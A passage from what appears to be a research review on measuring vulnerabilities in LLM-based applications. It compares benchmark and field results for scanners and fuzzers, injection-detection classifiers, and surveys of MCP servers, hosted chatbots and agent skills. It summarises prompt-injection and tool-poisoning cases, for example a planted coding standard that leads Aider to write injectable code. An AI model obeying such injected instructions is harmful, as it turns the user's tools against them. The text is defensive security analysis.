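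Attacks can also become outdated, because a developer can train a new model to resist published attack texts. The attack success rate on an old benchmark would then fall even if new wording still worked. Liang and colleagues' comparison has the reverse limit, since it measures what a 2026 attacker could do to GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, rather than to a newer model.

Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition, reported by Dziemian and colleagues in 2026, in which participants tried to inject instructions into 13 models, including leading ones with their defences in place. Every model failed at least once, and participants succeeded more than 8,000 times across 41 scenarios. This is good evidence that attacks on those models were possible in the tested scenarios. The number of successes depends on how many people tried and how often, so it doesn't show what share of attempts succeeded.

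### Flaws that survive a change of model

Suppose the mail assistant gets its tools from an MCP server that does not check who is calling. An attacker who can reach the server can call the file tool directly, without sending an email or manipulating a model. The attack works the same way whichever model the assistant uses, until the server's code or configuration changes. A single successful test of this attack is therefore much more durable evidence than a successful test of prompt injection.

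Many flaws lie in between. The unguarded send tool remains a flaw under every model, but a stranger can exploit it by email only if the model follows the stranger's instruction. Alpay and Alpay separate the two parts. Let $q$ be the share of attacks in which the injected instruction reaches the model, and $p$ the chance that the model then attempts the forbidden action. Let $r$ be the share of forbidden attempts that a final check in the code fails to stop. If the model never attempts the action without seeing the instruction, the risk is

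$$r \times q \times p.$$

Suppose a filter removes 90% of hostile emails, and the model obeys 30% of those that get through. Without a final check ($r = 1$), 3% of attacks succeed. If a new model obeys 60%, the success rate doubles to 6%. If the send tool stops 19 of every 20 forbidden messages, the success rate falls to 0.15% for the old model and 0.3% for the new one.

Shayoni and colleagues' policy gate had the same result with three very different models because it is a final check that stops every change without an approval record. They also tested the gate without any model, so a new language model would not alter the result of that test. The gate allowed all 10 properly approved changes and blocked all 90 versions with errors in the approval details.

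Identical results on several models don't prove that a flaw is in the code, though. In the four scenarios that involve sensitive network details, all three undefended models took the unsafe action, but they may share a tendency that a better-trained model would not have. To check whether the code is at fault, a tester can replay fixed tool calls, much as Ma and colleagues replay fixed payloads. If the server lets an unauthorised caller read a file, the missing check is in the code. If the harm requires the model to choose a tool it is allowed to use, the tester has to measure the success rate again for each new model.

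## Do results on seeded benchmarks carry over to real applications?

Few studies run the same tool on a seeded benchmark and on applications outside it. In those that do, the tool usually scores lower on the outside applications, sometimes much lower. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the benchmark, because the applications, the testers and the definition of success tend to change at the same time.

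### Agent Audit on its makers' benchmark

Agent Audit, the scanner that found 40 of 42 annotated vulnerabilities, checks an application without running it. It looks for exposed keys, MCP configurations that grant too much access, and places where text from a user or a model can reach a dangerous operation.

Zhang and colleagues built the Agent-Vuln-Bench benchmark themselves. Of its 42 vulnerabilities, 19 involve injection or code execution, 9 involve MCP components, and 14 involve data or authentication. One of the flaws reproduced from the LangChain framework let an attacker run code through a tool for solving maths problems. A detection counts if the scanner reports the right file and line. Agent Audit found all 19 injection or code execution flaws, and its six false alarms all flagged safe MCP settings.

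The same team wrote Agent Audit's 57 rules and chose the benchmark's vulnerabilities, so the rules may fit those vulnerabilities unusually well. For example, three samples contain attacks specific to MCP, and the scanner has a dedicated rule for each of those attacks. A benchmark like this shows that the rules work as intended, but it is a weaker test of whether they cover the mistakes other developers make.

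The figures for the rival scanner Bandit also need checking. Its hits and misses cover only 37 of the 42 vulnerabilities, and the paper doesn't explain why. The paper also reports that Bandit found one vulnerability that both other scanners missed. This must be one of the two that Agent Audit missed, but both are in a sample written in TypeScript and Markdown, and Bandit analyses Python. These discrepancies don't affect Agent Audit's own score, but they make the comparison with Bandit less reliable.

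### The same scanner on Langflow and Aider

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared Agent Audit with two systems that attack an application while it runs. It tested them on two popular open-source applications: Langflow, a visual tool for building LLM-based applications, and Aider, a coding assistant that works in a terminal. One of the attacking systems was AgentFuzz, introduced in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The other was the paper's own system, AgentLens, which maps an application's components and safeguards, looks for a path from outside input to a dangerous operation, and tries the attack in a conversation of up to five turns.

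The table gives the number of vulnerabilities that each tool reported and that manual inspection then validated:

| Application | Agent Audit | AgentFuzz | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Aider | 3 | 0 | 8 |

Lv and colleagues don't report how many vulnerabilities more than one tool found, so the three tools found between 19 and 25 distinct vulnerabilities in total. Agent Audit found three, or 12% to 16% of the known vulnerabilities in these two applications. On Agent-Vuln-Bench it had found 95%, and the lower end of the confidence interval was above 80%.

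A likely reason is that Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. That may be enough for a short benchmark sample, but Langflow had about 45,000 lines of code when Liu and colleagues tested it. Python programs also often choose which function to call at run time, so a tool that only reads the code can miss the connection. Liu and colleagues examined 25 flaws missed by LLMSmith, another tool that reads code, and attributed 9 of the misses to these indirect calls. The other 16 occurred because LLMSmith's list of dangerous operations was too short.

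Nobody has tested this explanation on Agent Audit. One test would be to move the input and the dangerous operation into separate functions in each of the 19 injection flaws it found, then run the scanner again.

### Why zero on Langflow is suggestive and not decisive

On Agent-Vuln-Bench, the scanner only has to locate the flaw in the code, whereas a report on Langflow counted only if the problem led to a security violation when the application ran. For instance, Agent Audit flagged dummy keys in Langflow's test files as exposed credentials, but Lv and colleagues found the keys harmless.

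The stricter criterion is better for showing that an attacker can exploit a flaw, but it excludes some real problems, such as a working key in a configuration file, which is dangerous even if no prompt can make the application misuse it. Exposed credentials account for 12 of the 42 benchmark vulnerabilities. If Langflow contained no real exposed credentials, the test could not show whether Agent Audit can find them.

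The set of known flaws also favours AgentLens, because AgentLens found most of them. In one of its published findings, an attacker can add text to a project's coding standard, a document that tells programmers how to write code, and lead Aider to write database code open to injection. Agent Audit doesn't simulate injected prompts, so it has little chance of finding such a flaw. Its makers consider this outside its scope, but a company checking whether Aider is safe to use would still want to know about the flaw.

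Lv and colleagues were testing a competitor, and they acknowledge that the configuration of the other tools may have affected the results. Agent Audit sorts its reports into four confidence levels and lowers its confidence in keys found in test files. Lv and colleagues don't specify which levels they counted. Including the lowest levels would explain some of the false alarms, but not the missing true detections.

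The comparison also covers only two applications. Agent Audit did better than AgentFuzz on Aider and worse on Langflow, so the ranking of the two tools depends on which application is tested. These results are enough to show that a company shouldn't expect Agent Audit to find 95% of the exploitable flaws in a whole application, but not to estimate the share it would find.

### Holding out whole datasets

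A cleaner experiment keeps the tool and the scoring the same and changes only the source of the test cases. *When Benchmarks Lie* does this for classifiers meant to detect malicious text, such as a filter that checks emails before a mail assistant reads them. The classifiers in the main experiment apply logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to a language model's internal activity as it reads the text.

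The paper combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The texts include prompt injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests, and ordinary emails and questions. In the usual test, the classifier trains on some texts from every dataset and is scored on other texts from the same datasets. In the stricter test, it trains on all but one dataset and is scored on the one left out. The paper merges two nearly identical datasets, leaving 17, and repeats the stricter test for each.

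The main measure is the AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. The classifier put 0.4% of such pairs in the wrong order in the usual test and 8.8% in the stricter one. Some of this drop in AUC may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, since a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

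The usual test also hid large differences between language models:

| Language model | AUC, usual test | AUC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

In the usual test, all four classifiers look almost perfect and Llama ranks last. When whole datasets are left out of training, Llama is a close second and the two Qwen models are far behind. The difference can be extreme on a single dataset such as InjecAgent, a collection of injections hidden in tool output, where the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of attacks and the one based on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

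The size of the drop also depends on the dataset. Six of them came with an official test set, which allows a comparison of the Llama classifier's accuracy:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, usual test | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
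| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy figures for a dataset come from different samples of its texts, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

The Enron dataset consists of ordinary business emails, so every error on it is a false alarm. The false-alarm rate was 0.8% in the usual test and 17.4% when the classifier had not been trained on Enron emails. If a company put this classifier in front of the mail assistant and the higher rate held for its own mail, the filter would hold back about 17 of every 100 harmless messages, compared with about one at the rate from the usual test.

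### Why the classifiers did worse

A classifier can do well in the usual test by recognising which dataset a text came from. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those, knowing the dataset is enough to know the label. *When Benchmarks Lie* trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset each text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mix of harmless and malicious texts. The paper also identified 14 features of the text that seemed to help only when a particular dataset was in the training data. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so the paper doesn't claim that these features caused the drop. None of the seven standard remedies it tested, including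 giving some training examples more weight, changed the results by more than two points.

Detectors already trained by other developers also did badly on this collection. One from ProtectAI flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts but caught just 8% of indirect injections. One from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

These results are good evidence that a high score on familiar datasets doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. They don't show how well the classifiers would work in a deployed application, because the held-out datasets are public collections too. The paper notes that holding out a dataset understates the drop if the remaining datasets were built similarly, and that unrepresentative datasets could bias the result in either direction. It also doesn't test attackers who rewrite a message after the filter blocks it.

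A rule-based scanner doesn't learn from data as these classifiers do, but its developers can still adjust the rules until they work on familiar examples. Agent Audit's developers set its confidence thresholds by trial. The nearest equivalent of leaving out a dataset would be to test Agent Audit on projects that nobody consulted while writing or adjusting the rules.

### AgentFuzz in 20 applications

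AgentFuzz has no benchmark score to compare with its results on real applications. Liu and colleagues tried to assemble a benchmark of known flaws but could not find enough published exploits, so they tested AgentFuzz directly on 20 open-source applications, each with a web service and more than 1,000 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity).

AgentFuzz first finds every place where an application's code calls a dangerous function, such as one that executes text as code. A language model then writes an ordinary-looking request that should lead the application to that place. AgentFuzz records how close the application gets and rewrites the request to get closer. Once a request reaches the dangerous function, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test command and checks whether the command reaches the function too.

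The 20 applications contained 828 such places. AgentFuzz reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 applications, and Liu and colleagues confirmed all of them by hand. They then replaced the harmless command with a malicious one and found that an attacker could exploit all 34, though 14 required extra text to get past the model's instructions or safety training, and 5 required escaping a restricted environment. The paper mostly gives the number of CVE entries as 23, but once gives it as 27.

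LLMSmith, which analyzes the code without testing it, found only 10 of the 34 flaws and raised 332 false alarms on the same applications. A developer using it would have had to check about 34 reports for each real flaw.

These results show that AgentFuzz can find serious flaws in software its makers didn't write or alter. But field results don't necessarily transfer to other applications either. When Lv and colleagues tried AgentFuzz on Aider, it identified 44 dangerous calls and wrote 30 initial requests, but none of the requests reached a dangerous call. AgentFuzz's makers had selected applications with a web service, while Aider runs in a terminal.

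### Why new discoveries give no recall

A newly found flaw is valuable because the developers can fix it. If someone has confirmed every report, as with AgentFuzz, the tool's precision in the field is also known. Recall remains unknown because calculating it requires the total number of flaws, including those nobody has found.

Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz had a recall of 97%, finding 34 of 35 flaws. They describe the 35 as all the vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz and LLMSmith found between them. But AgentFuzz's 34 include all 10 that LLMSmith found, so the total should be 34. The extra flaw probably turned up in a manual check. Either way, the 97% is AgentFuzz's recall on a list made up almost entirely of its own findings.

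The manual check is more informative. Liu and colleagues randomly selected 83 of the dangerous calls that AgentFuzz had not reported as vulnerable and read the surrounding code. An attacker couldn't control the input in 78 cases, and strict checks protected another 4. The remaining one was a real vulnerability in Devika, a coding agent. The attacker's text is stored in one message and does its damage in a later one, but AgentFuzz tests only single messages.

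If each of the 34 vulnerabilities corresponds to one call, AgentFuzz left 794 calls unreported. Reviewers found one vulnerability in a random sample of 83 unreported calls, which suggests that about 10 of the 794 are vulnerable and would put AgentFuzz's recall at about 78%. The sample is small, so the 95% Wilson interval runs from 2 to 52 missed vulnerabilities, or a recall between 40% and 95%. This estimate is much less precise than the published 97%, but it is based on a random sample of what the tool didn't report. It still covers only functions on AgentFuzz's list and assumes that the reviewers overlooked nothing.

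Comparing the findings of two tools can also be misleading. The capture-recapture method, which inspired bug planting, uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how much both have missed. AgentFuzz found all 10 of LLMSmith's flaws, so the method would estimate that there are 34 flaws in total and none left to find. The flaw in Devika shows this estimate is wrong. The method assumes the two searches are independent, but both tools look for similar flaws and probably find the same easy ones.

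Later tools found many more flaws by looking for other kinds. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 applications, 13 of which were also in AgentFuzz's set. It reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of these vulnerabilities involve several tools used in sequence, such as downloading a file and then running it. We can't conclude that AgentFuzz missed more than 300 flaws, because the applications had changed and the counting rules differ. The 365 vulnerabilities end in at most 199 dangerous tools, so fixing one tool may remove several vulnerabilities. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* looked for flaws that let an attacker make an agent use up its computing resources, and found 36 new ones in 16 of 20 widely used agents.

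AgentLens has both a benchmark score and field results. It found 15 of 20 published flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, a recall of 75%. On its own, Claude Opus 4.6, the language model AgentLens uses, found at most two of them in any of three attempts, so memory of the published records is unlikely to explain most of the score. AgentLens also found 44 vulnerabilities in five coding agents. If its recall was 75% there too, the five agents had about 59 vulnerabilities, and 15 are still hidden. But somebody had already found the published flaws, so the hidden ones may be harder to find. Lv and colleagues make no such estimate and state that they can't establish how many flaws remain.

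### Whole applications as test material

One way to make benchmarks more realistic, taken from research on ordinary software, is to use whole applications instead of short samples. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) contains 26 Python web projects, with hand labels for 676 vulnerabilities and for 120 pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. The safe code tests whether a scanner analyses what code does or only matches suspicious patterns.

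The scanner Semgrep had fairly similar recall on RealVuln (17.5%) and Agent-Vuln-Bench (23.8%), but its precision was 20.5% on RealVuln and 100% on Agent-Vuln-Bench. Whole projects contain much more code in which a scanner can raise false alarms. The scoring rules may also contribute, because RealVuln counts any report that matches no label as false, even if it describes a real flaw that the labellers missed.

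All 26 projects in RealVuln are deliberately vulnerable applications made for teaching or hacking competitions. They contain 676 flaws in about 20,000 lines, or about one every 30 lines. Pellew and Raza acknowledge that this is denser than typical production code. The projects are also public, so language models may have seen them in training. RealVuln therefore makes the code around the flaws more realistic, but not the frequency or origin of the flaws.

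Pellew and Raza also sell one of the scanners tested, Kolega.Dev. It ranks first on their preferred score, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision, but sixth when both count equally.

### Testing security properties in real applications

The other approach is to use real applications without planting flaws. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 actively maintained Android apps and 495 automatic checks, called probes. Each probe tests a property that should hold whatever the attacker does, such as that one user can't read another's private files. AI agents attacked the apps, and the probes showed whether any property had failed.

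A probe can detect a flaw that nobody knew about when the probe was written. Home Assistant, which controls devices in a home, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives. Only the Home Assistant app should be able to report the phone's location. One of the AI agents discovered that any other app on the phone could send a false location, and the probe detected the change. Building and running the benchmark exposed 23 previously unreported flaws. The apps' maintainers have confirmed 12 so far, and 6 have public CVE records.

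General checks, such as whether the app crashed or a planted secret leaked, never detected anything. All 124 successful attacks violated a property specific to the app, so this method depends on people who understand what each app is supposed to guarantee. In a control run with an attack that did nothing, none of the probes reported a violation.

The same idea would work for a deployed mail assistant. A tester could take the real product, write probes for rules such as "no message goes to a new address without the user's approval", and let attackers try to break those rules. Any flaw they found would be organic, and the verifier wouldn't depend on a particular decoy string. If no probe detected a violation, the tester would know only that these attacks broke none of the listed rules. Other attacks might succeed, and the list might omit a rule that matters, such as one against deleting mail.

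## How common are vulnerabilities in deployed AI applications?

Tests on real products can find organic flaws, but measuring how common they are requires testing many applications from a defined population. No study described here has done that for deployed LLM-based applications as a whole. Shares calculated from the field studies range from 0.3% to 92%, mainly because the studies count different things. Three of the six main studies examine MCP servers, which are easier to list and scan than finished applications such as the mail assistant.

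### MCP servers on the public internet

In *Exposed by Design*, a preprint by an independent security researcher, Padilla (2026) tested running servers instead of reading their code. The target population is MCP servers that anyone can reach over the internet. Padilla collected candidate addresses from 11 sources, including package registries, MCP directories and internet-wide scanning services, then kept the addresses that correctly completed the protocol's opening exchange. Four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 distinct servers.

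Padilla then ran his own testing tool, Corvus, on 414 of the servers. Corvus calls a server's tools with inputs such as shell characters and internal network addresses, and looks for responses that suggest a vulnerability. Padilla reviewed the high-confidence results by hand and filed 68 security advisories. In one case, a search tool passed its input directly into a database query. In another, a tool that fetches web pages accepted the internal address where a cloud provider issues credentials. The evidence was a delay of 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for another address, which suggests that the server tried to connect but doesn't show that it would have received any credentials.

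The 640 servers are not a random sample. Censys, a company that scans the internet, listed about 21,000 MCP endpoints in May 2026, so Padilla's set is about 3% of that number. He also could not reach servers that run only on a user's own machine, which he thinks may be the majority.

### Why 68 vulnerabilities on 414 servers is not a prevalence of 16%

Dividing the 68 vulnerabilities by the 414 servers gives 16%, but this is the share of vulnerable servers only if each vulnerability is on a different server. If each affected server had two, only 34 servers would be vulnerable, or 8%. The share could also be higher than 16%, because each advisory names a software package and several of the 414 servers may run the same package. Padilla doesn't report how many distinct servers had a confirmed vulnerability, so readers can't work out the prevalence.

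The two numbers may not cover the same period. Padilla says the 68 advisories came from about ten weeks of work, whereas the four scans took place within ten days.

The automated results do count servers. Corvus flagged command injection on 38 of the 414 servers (9%) and tool poisoning (hostile instructions in the tool descriptions that a model reads) on 47. Its counts for all categories except authentication add up to 275, about four times the number of advisories, but some servers appear in several categories. Padilla has not yet measured how often Corvus raises false alarms or misses flaws, and he asks readers to treat these counts as estimates.

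### Why a server without OAuth is not always flawed

The paper reports that 380 of the 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. A server without OAuth is not necessarily vulnerable, because the MCP specification makes it optional. The server may check an API key instead, or it may need no login at all if it only publishes public information such as bus timetables.

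A more relevant figure comes from the third scan, in which 106 of 464 servers (23%) exposed tools without requiring a credential. The severity depends on what the tools do. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands for anyone who asked, but one server can offer many such tools, so this count doesn't show how many servers were affected. He rated servers with such tools as critical, and the third scan found 41 of them, or 8.8% of the servers confirmed that day. He identified the tools from their names, descriptions and parameters, and sent only harmless probes. Some of the tools may run commands only in an isolated environment, where they can do little damage.

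Padilla's selection of servers also raises the 91.8% figure. A server that answered the opening exchange with an authentication error was not tested, and according to the paper's ethics section, he tested only servers that did not require authentication. This excluded many of the servers most likely to use OAuth.

Between 59% and 95% of the 640 confirmed servers lacked OAuth, depending on how many of the 226 unaudited servers used it. No such range can be calculated for all reachable MCP servers, because the 640 exclude the candidates that refused the opening exchange. Padilla mentions an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues that checked only authentication on 7,973 servers and also found that most lacked OAuth.

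Padilla acknowledges most of these problems in the validity section. He writes that he cannot say how large the bias from excluding servers could be, and that reviewing the findings by himself may have led him to confirm what he expected. He still expects a new sample from the same period to give similar overall rates, but nobody has yet repeated the study to test this.

### Servers that disappear within three days

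Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the fourth, three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as test versions that a hosting service removes automatically.

Part of the turnover may come from the scanner. Between the second and third scans, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, while the number of candidate addresses rose by 13%. The number of live servers is unlikely to have tripled in three days, so the scanner probably became better at confirming them. If its success varied that much, the fourth scan may also have missed some of the 193 servers. Others may have been offline for an hour.

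Server turnover can change prevalence even if nobody adds or fixes a flaw. Between the two scans, 9 of the 41 critical servers disappeared (22%), compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). The share of critical servers rose from 8.8% to 11.8%, mostly because of this difference.

The measured rate also depends on whether a study counts the servers running on one day or all those that ran during a month. Suppose 100 servers run all month and 30% of them are vulnerable. Every day, developers also start 50 servers that last one day, and 10% of those are vulnerable. On any given day, 35 of 150 running servers are vulnerable, or 23%. Over 30 days, 180 of 1,600 are, or 11%. An attacker looking for a target today would find 23% of servers vulnerable, while a hosting company reviewing every server its customers ran that month would find 11%.

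### Hosted chatbots that leave their assigned task

*Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied applications on four platforms where people build and share customised chatbots, including OpenAI's GPTs and ByteDance's Coze. It collected descriptions of 807,207 applications and tested the 50 or so most popular on each platform, 199 in total. The tests checked whether an ordinary user could get an application to do work outside its purpose, such as making a translation tool write code.

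Of the 199 applications, 178 (89%) were classed as potentially affected, meaning that each completed tasks from more than 15 categories or carried out a malicious task. This figure covers only popular applications and gives each platform nearly equal weight, although GPTs has more than 3 million applications and Coze about 200,000. Results differed by platform. All 50 applications on GPTs completed tasks from more than 10 categories, partly because OpenAI supplies web search and image generation by default.

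Whether 89% is a rate of vulnerability depends on the definition. If a translation app writes a poem on request, the developer may pay for computing the app was never meant to do, but no data leaks and no tool runs without permission. A more worrying result is that 17 of the 199 applications, about 9%, carried out malicious tasks without any rewording of the request. That figure also doesn't measure how many applications would let a stranger reach another user's files, which is the danger in the mail scenario.

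*Prompt Injection Attack against LLM-Integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack method called HouYi on 36 applications and found 31 of them (86%) susceptible. This percentage is close to the newer one, but that isn't evidence that the risk stayed the same between the two studies, because the 2023 figure measures susceptibility to a particular attack and the newer one mostly measures whether applications will do unrelated work. The 2023 figure is now mainly of historical interest because the models behind such applications have changed.

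### Source code: 0.3% or 86%

Two studies examined the source code of MCP servers on GitHub and reached figures that differ by a factor of about 300. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) collected 47,647 public repositories by searching for keywords and topic tags. Removing client programs, documentation, copies and servers in less common languages left 39,884.

The scanner searches a server's code for a path from a tool's arguments to a dangerous operation. It then starts the server and writes prompts until an agent triggers the flaw. A finding counted only if the attack had a visible effect. The scanner confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, of which 67 had received CVE numbers when the paper appeared.

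That is one vulnerability for every 376 repositories, or 0.27%. The true share of vulnerable repositories is probably higher, for several reasons:

- The tool looks for only three types of flaw: command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses of the attacker's choice.
- The 106 exclude flaws that were already public, and the team's own test set contains 63 servers with such flaws.
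- Some servers depend on outside services and can't start in a test environment. They remain in the 39,884 but can't produce a confirmed finding.
- The agent sometimes repairs the attack by accident. In one case, it kept removing the quotation marks and semicolons that the attack needed, and the tool took eight rounds to get a working attack through.

Sun and colleagues report that the tool missed 10 of 130 servers with known vulnerabilities. But 67 of the 130 were included because the tool itself had found them earlier. If it found all 67 again, it found 53 of the other 63, a recall of 84%. The researchers had also made sure that all 63 could run, so the recall over all 39,884 repositories is probably lower.

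To measure false alarms, the team sampled 130 servers from the full collection, matched to the vulnerable set by language and number of tools, and two experts checked that none had an exploitable flaw of the relevant types. If the experts rejected any candidates because they were vulnerable, the share they rejected would be a better estimate of prevalence, but the paper's description of the sample doesn't include it.

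Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) obtained the much higher figure in *MCP-in-SoS*. On 5 January 2026, they downloaded 222 Python repositories that implement an MCP server, had more than 100 stars and had been active since the start of 2025. Three code analysers reported at least one weakness in 191 repositories (86%), and 15,962 weaknesses in total.

These are automatic reports, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. One of the analysers used 54 queries that a language model had drafted. The researchers refined them until they ran without errors, but a query can run without errors and still flag code that has no weakness. If each of the 54 wrongly flagged just 2% of sound repositories, independently of the others, 66% of sound repositories would have at least one false report.

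Sun and colleagues tested a version of Cisco's analyser, another of the three. It flagged 32 of 130 non-vulnerable servers and missed 95 of 130 vulnerable ones. The two studies used different settings for the analyser, so these error rates don't apply exactly to the other study.

Some reported flaws may also be present in the code but harmless in use. Missing authorisation was the most widespread, reported in 154 of the 222 repositories. If a server runs only on its user's own computer, the operating system already limits who can call it, so the code may not need its own check.

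The gap is clearer for a single type of flaw. Kumar and colleagues report path traversal in 82 of 222 repositories, or 37%. Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 vulnerabilities of three types, including path traversal, in 39,884 repositories. Much of the difference probably comes from the standard of proof, because Kumar and colleagues count suspicious code, while Sun and colleagues count attacks that worked. Popular projects may also have more code and therefore more flaws.

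### The same add-ons under three scanners

Those two studies differ in both their repositories and their tests. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) instead applies different scanners to the same items, which are skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the agent OpenClaw. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The dataset covers the latest versions of 67,453 public skills as of 31 May 2026, nearly the whole registry.

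Three scanners checked almost all of them. VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus engines and looks for known malware. A static analyser searches for risky patterns in code and text. SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA, assesses what a skill tells the agent to do and how much access it requests. The share of problem skills depends on whose results count:

| Rule for counting a skill | Skills | Share |
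|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector flags it | 32,856 | 48.7% |
| VirusTotal flags it | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| The static analyser flags it | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| At least one scanner flags it | 35,600 | 52.8% |
| At least two scanners flag it | 6,447 | 9.6% |
| All three scanners flag it | 468 | 0.7% |
| The registry's own verdict is "malicious" | 206 | 0.3% |

The scanners agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. On Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the three pairs of scanners scored between 0.045 and 0.082. Which scanner flagged more skills depended on the registry's verdict. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the registry judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. Of the skills that the registry judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector flagged 75%.

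The scanners' results differ mainly because the scanners check for different things. For example, one skill openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gives it a risk score of 100 because it uses the login of an app on the user's computer, while the registry rates it clean. Both assessments are reasonable, since the skill has sensitive access and uses it as described. A majority vote wouldn't give the true prevalence, because it would discard most of the risks that only one scanner can detect.

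Koc and colleagues therefore decline to estimate how common malicious skills are. The registry's verdict can't serve as ground truth, because a language model produced it and the dataset has no human labels. The researchers work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, so they have an interest in presenting SkillSpector's many flags as useful advice instead of false alarms, but the counts are public and anyone can check them.

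The paper also cites an earlier audit by Koi Research, which found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%. In the later snapshot, the registry classified 0.3% of skills as malicious. The audit used different criteria, and the registry removes skills it finds to be malicious, so a later snapshot mostly contains the skills left after those removals. These figures therefore don't show whether ClawHub became safer.

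Malicious skills are also not organic vulnerabilities in the usual sense, because someone made them harmful on purpose. A skill's careless access to a user's files is closer to the flaws in the mail assistant.

### What 295 published advisories can show

An advisory is a public notice that a software package has a vulnerability. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisory database for advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mention LLM-related terms. They found 295, covering 133 packages. They read each package's documentation and judged that 84 exist mainly to run or coordinate language models. Those 84 account for 226 of the advisories.

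Like any collection of known flaws, this one leaves out sound software, because a package needed at least one advisory to be among the 84 studied. The average of 2.7 advisories per package doesn't measure risk, because it depends on how hard people have looked for flaws.

The study contains one proper random sample, 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues drew from the 260 concerning packages related or possibly related to LLMs. Two people classified them using OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications and labelled 18 as involving prompt injection. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 12% to 27%, though the true range is somewhat narrower because the sample includes more than a third of the 260. The interval applies only to those 260 advisories, so it doesn't estimate the share of applications open to prompt injection.

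Such counts also depend on how people classify flaws. The 24 published MCP flaws described earlier are classified by the mistake in the code, and none is listed as prompt injection. OWASP's categories can also describe how an attacker reaches that mistake.

Shifat and colleagues report no new kinds of coding weakness specific to LLM software. This fits the evidence that many flaws in LLM-based applications are conventional. However, the test is weak because the advisories use labels from an existing catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and a new kind of weakness would probably have received the closest available label.

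### Which types of flaw appear most often

The leading flaw in each study depends partly on what its test was able to find:

| Source | What it counts | Most frequent findings | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 414 running MCP servers | No OAuth (380), accepting malformed messages (52), tool poisoning (47) | Injected text that misleads the application's model |
| Zhang, Cui and colleagues | 199 hosted applications | Work outside the application's purpose, or malicious tasks (178) | Less popular applications |
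| Sun and colleagues | 106 confirmed vulnerabilities | Only command injection, path traversal and request forgery, by design | Authentication, database injection and flaws already public |
| Kumar and colleagues | 15,962 automatic reports | Missing authorisation (30%), exposed sensitive information (16%), missing authentication (15%) | Injected text that misleads the application's model |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills | In SkillSpector's results, excessive access (9,641) and tool poisoning (5,084) | What a skill does when it runs |
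| Shifat and colleagues | 295 advisories | Code injection (24), unsafe loading of stored data (22), command injection (22) | Flaws that nobody has disclosed |

Missing access checks are the most common problem in both the live scan of servers and the automatic reports on popular repositories. None appear among the 106 confirmed vulnerabilities because Sun and colleagues excluded authentication, so this absence is not evidence that such flaws are rare.

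All four studies of servers and packages found flaws that allow injection into commands, code or database queries. The studies used different tests and mostly different software, so their agreement is good evidence that developers keep making these mistakes. A benchmark without injection flaws would omit a well-documented problem. Benchmark designers can't use the counts to choose the right mix of flaws, though, because each study's percentages depend on how it searched.

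Prompt injection is the best-known danger of LLM-based applications, but it has the weakest field evidence. None of these studies measures how many deployed assistants would follow an instruction in a stranger's email. Padilla excludes attacks that work by misleading the application's model, as do Kumar and colleagues. Sun and colleagues use prompts to reach flaws in a server's code, but they keep rewriting each prompt until it works and don't report how often an ordinary injection succeeds.

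### Why the numbers cannot be pooled

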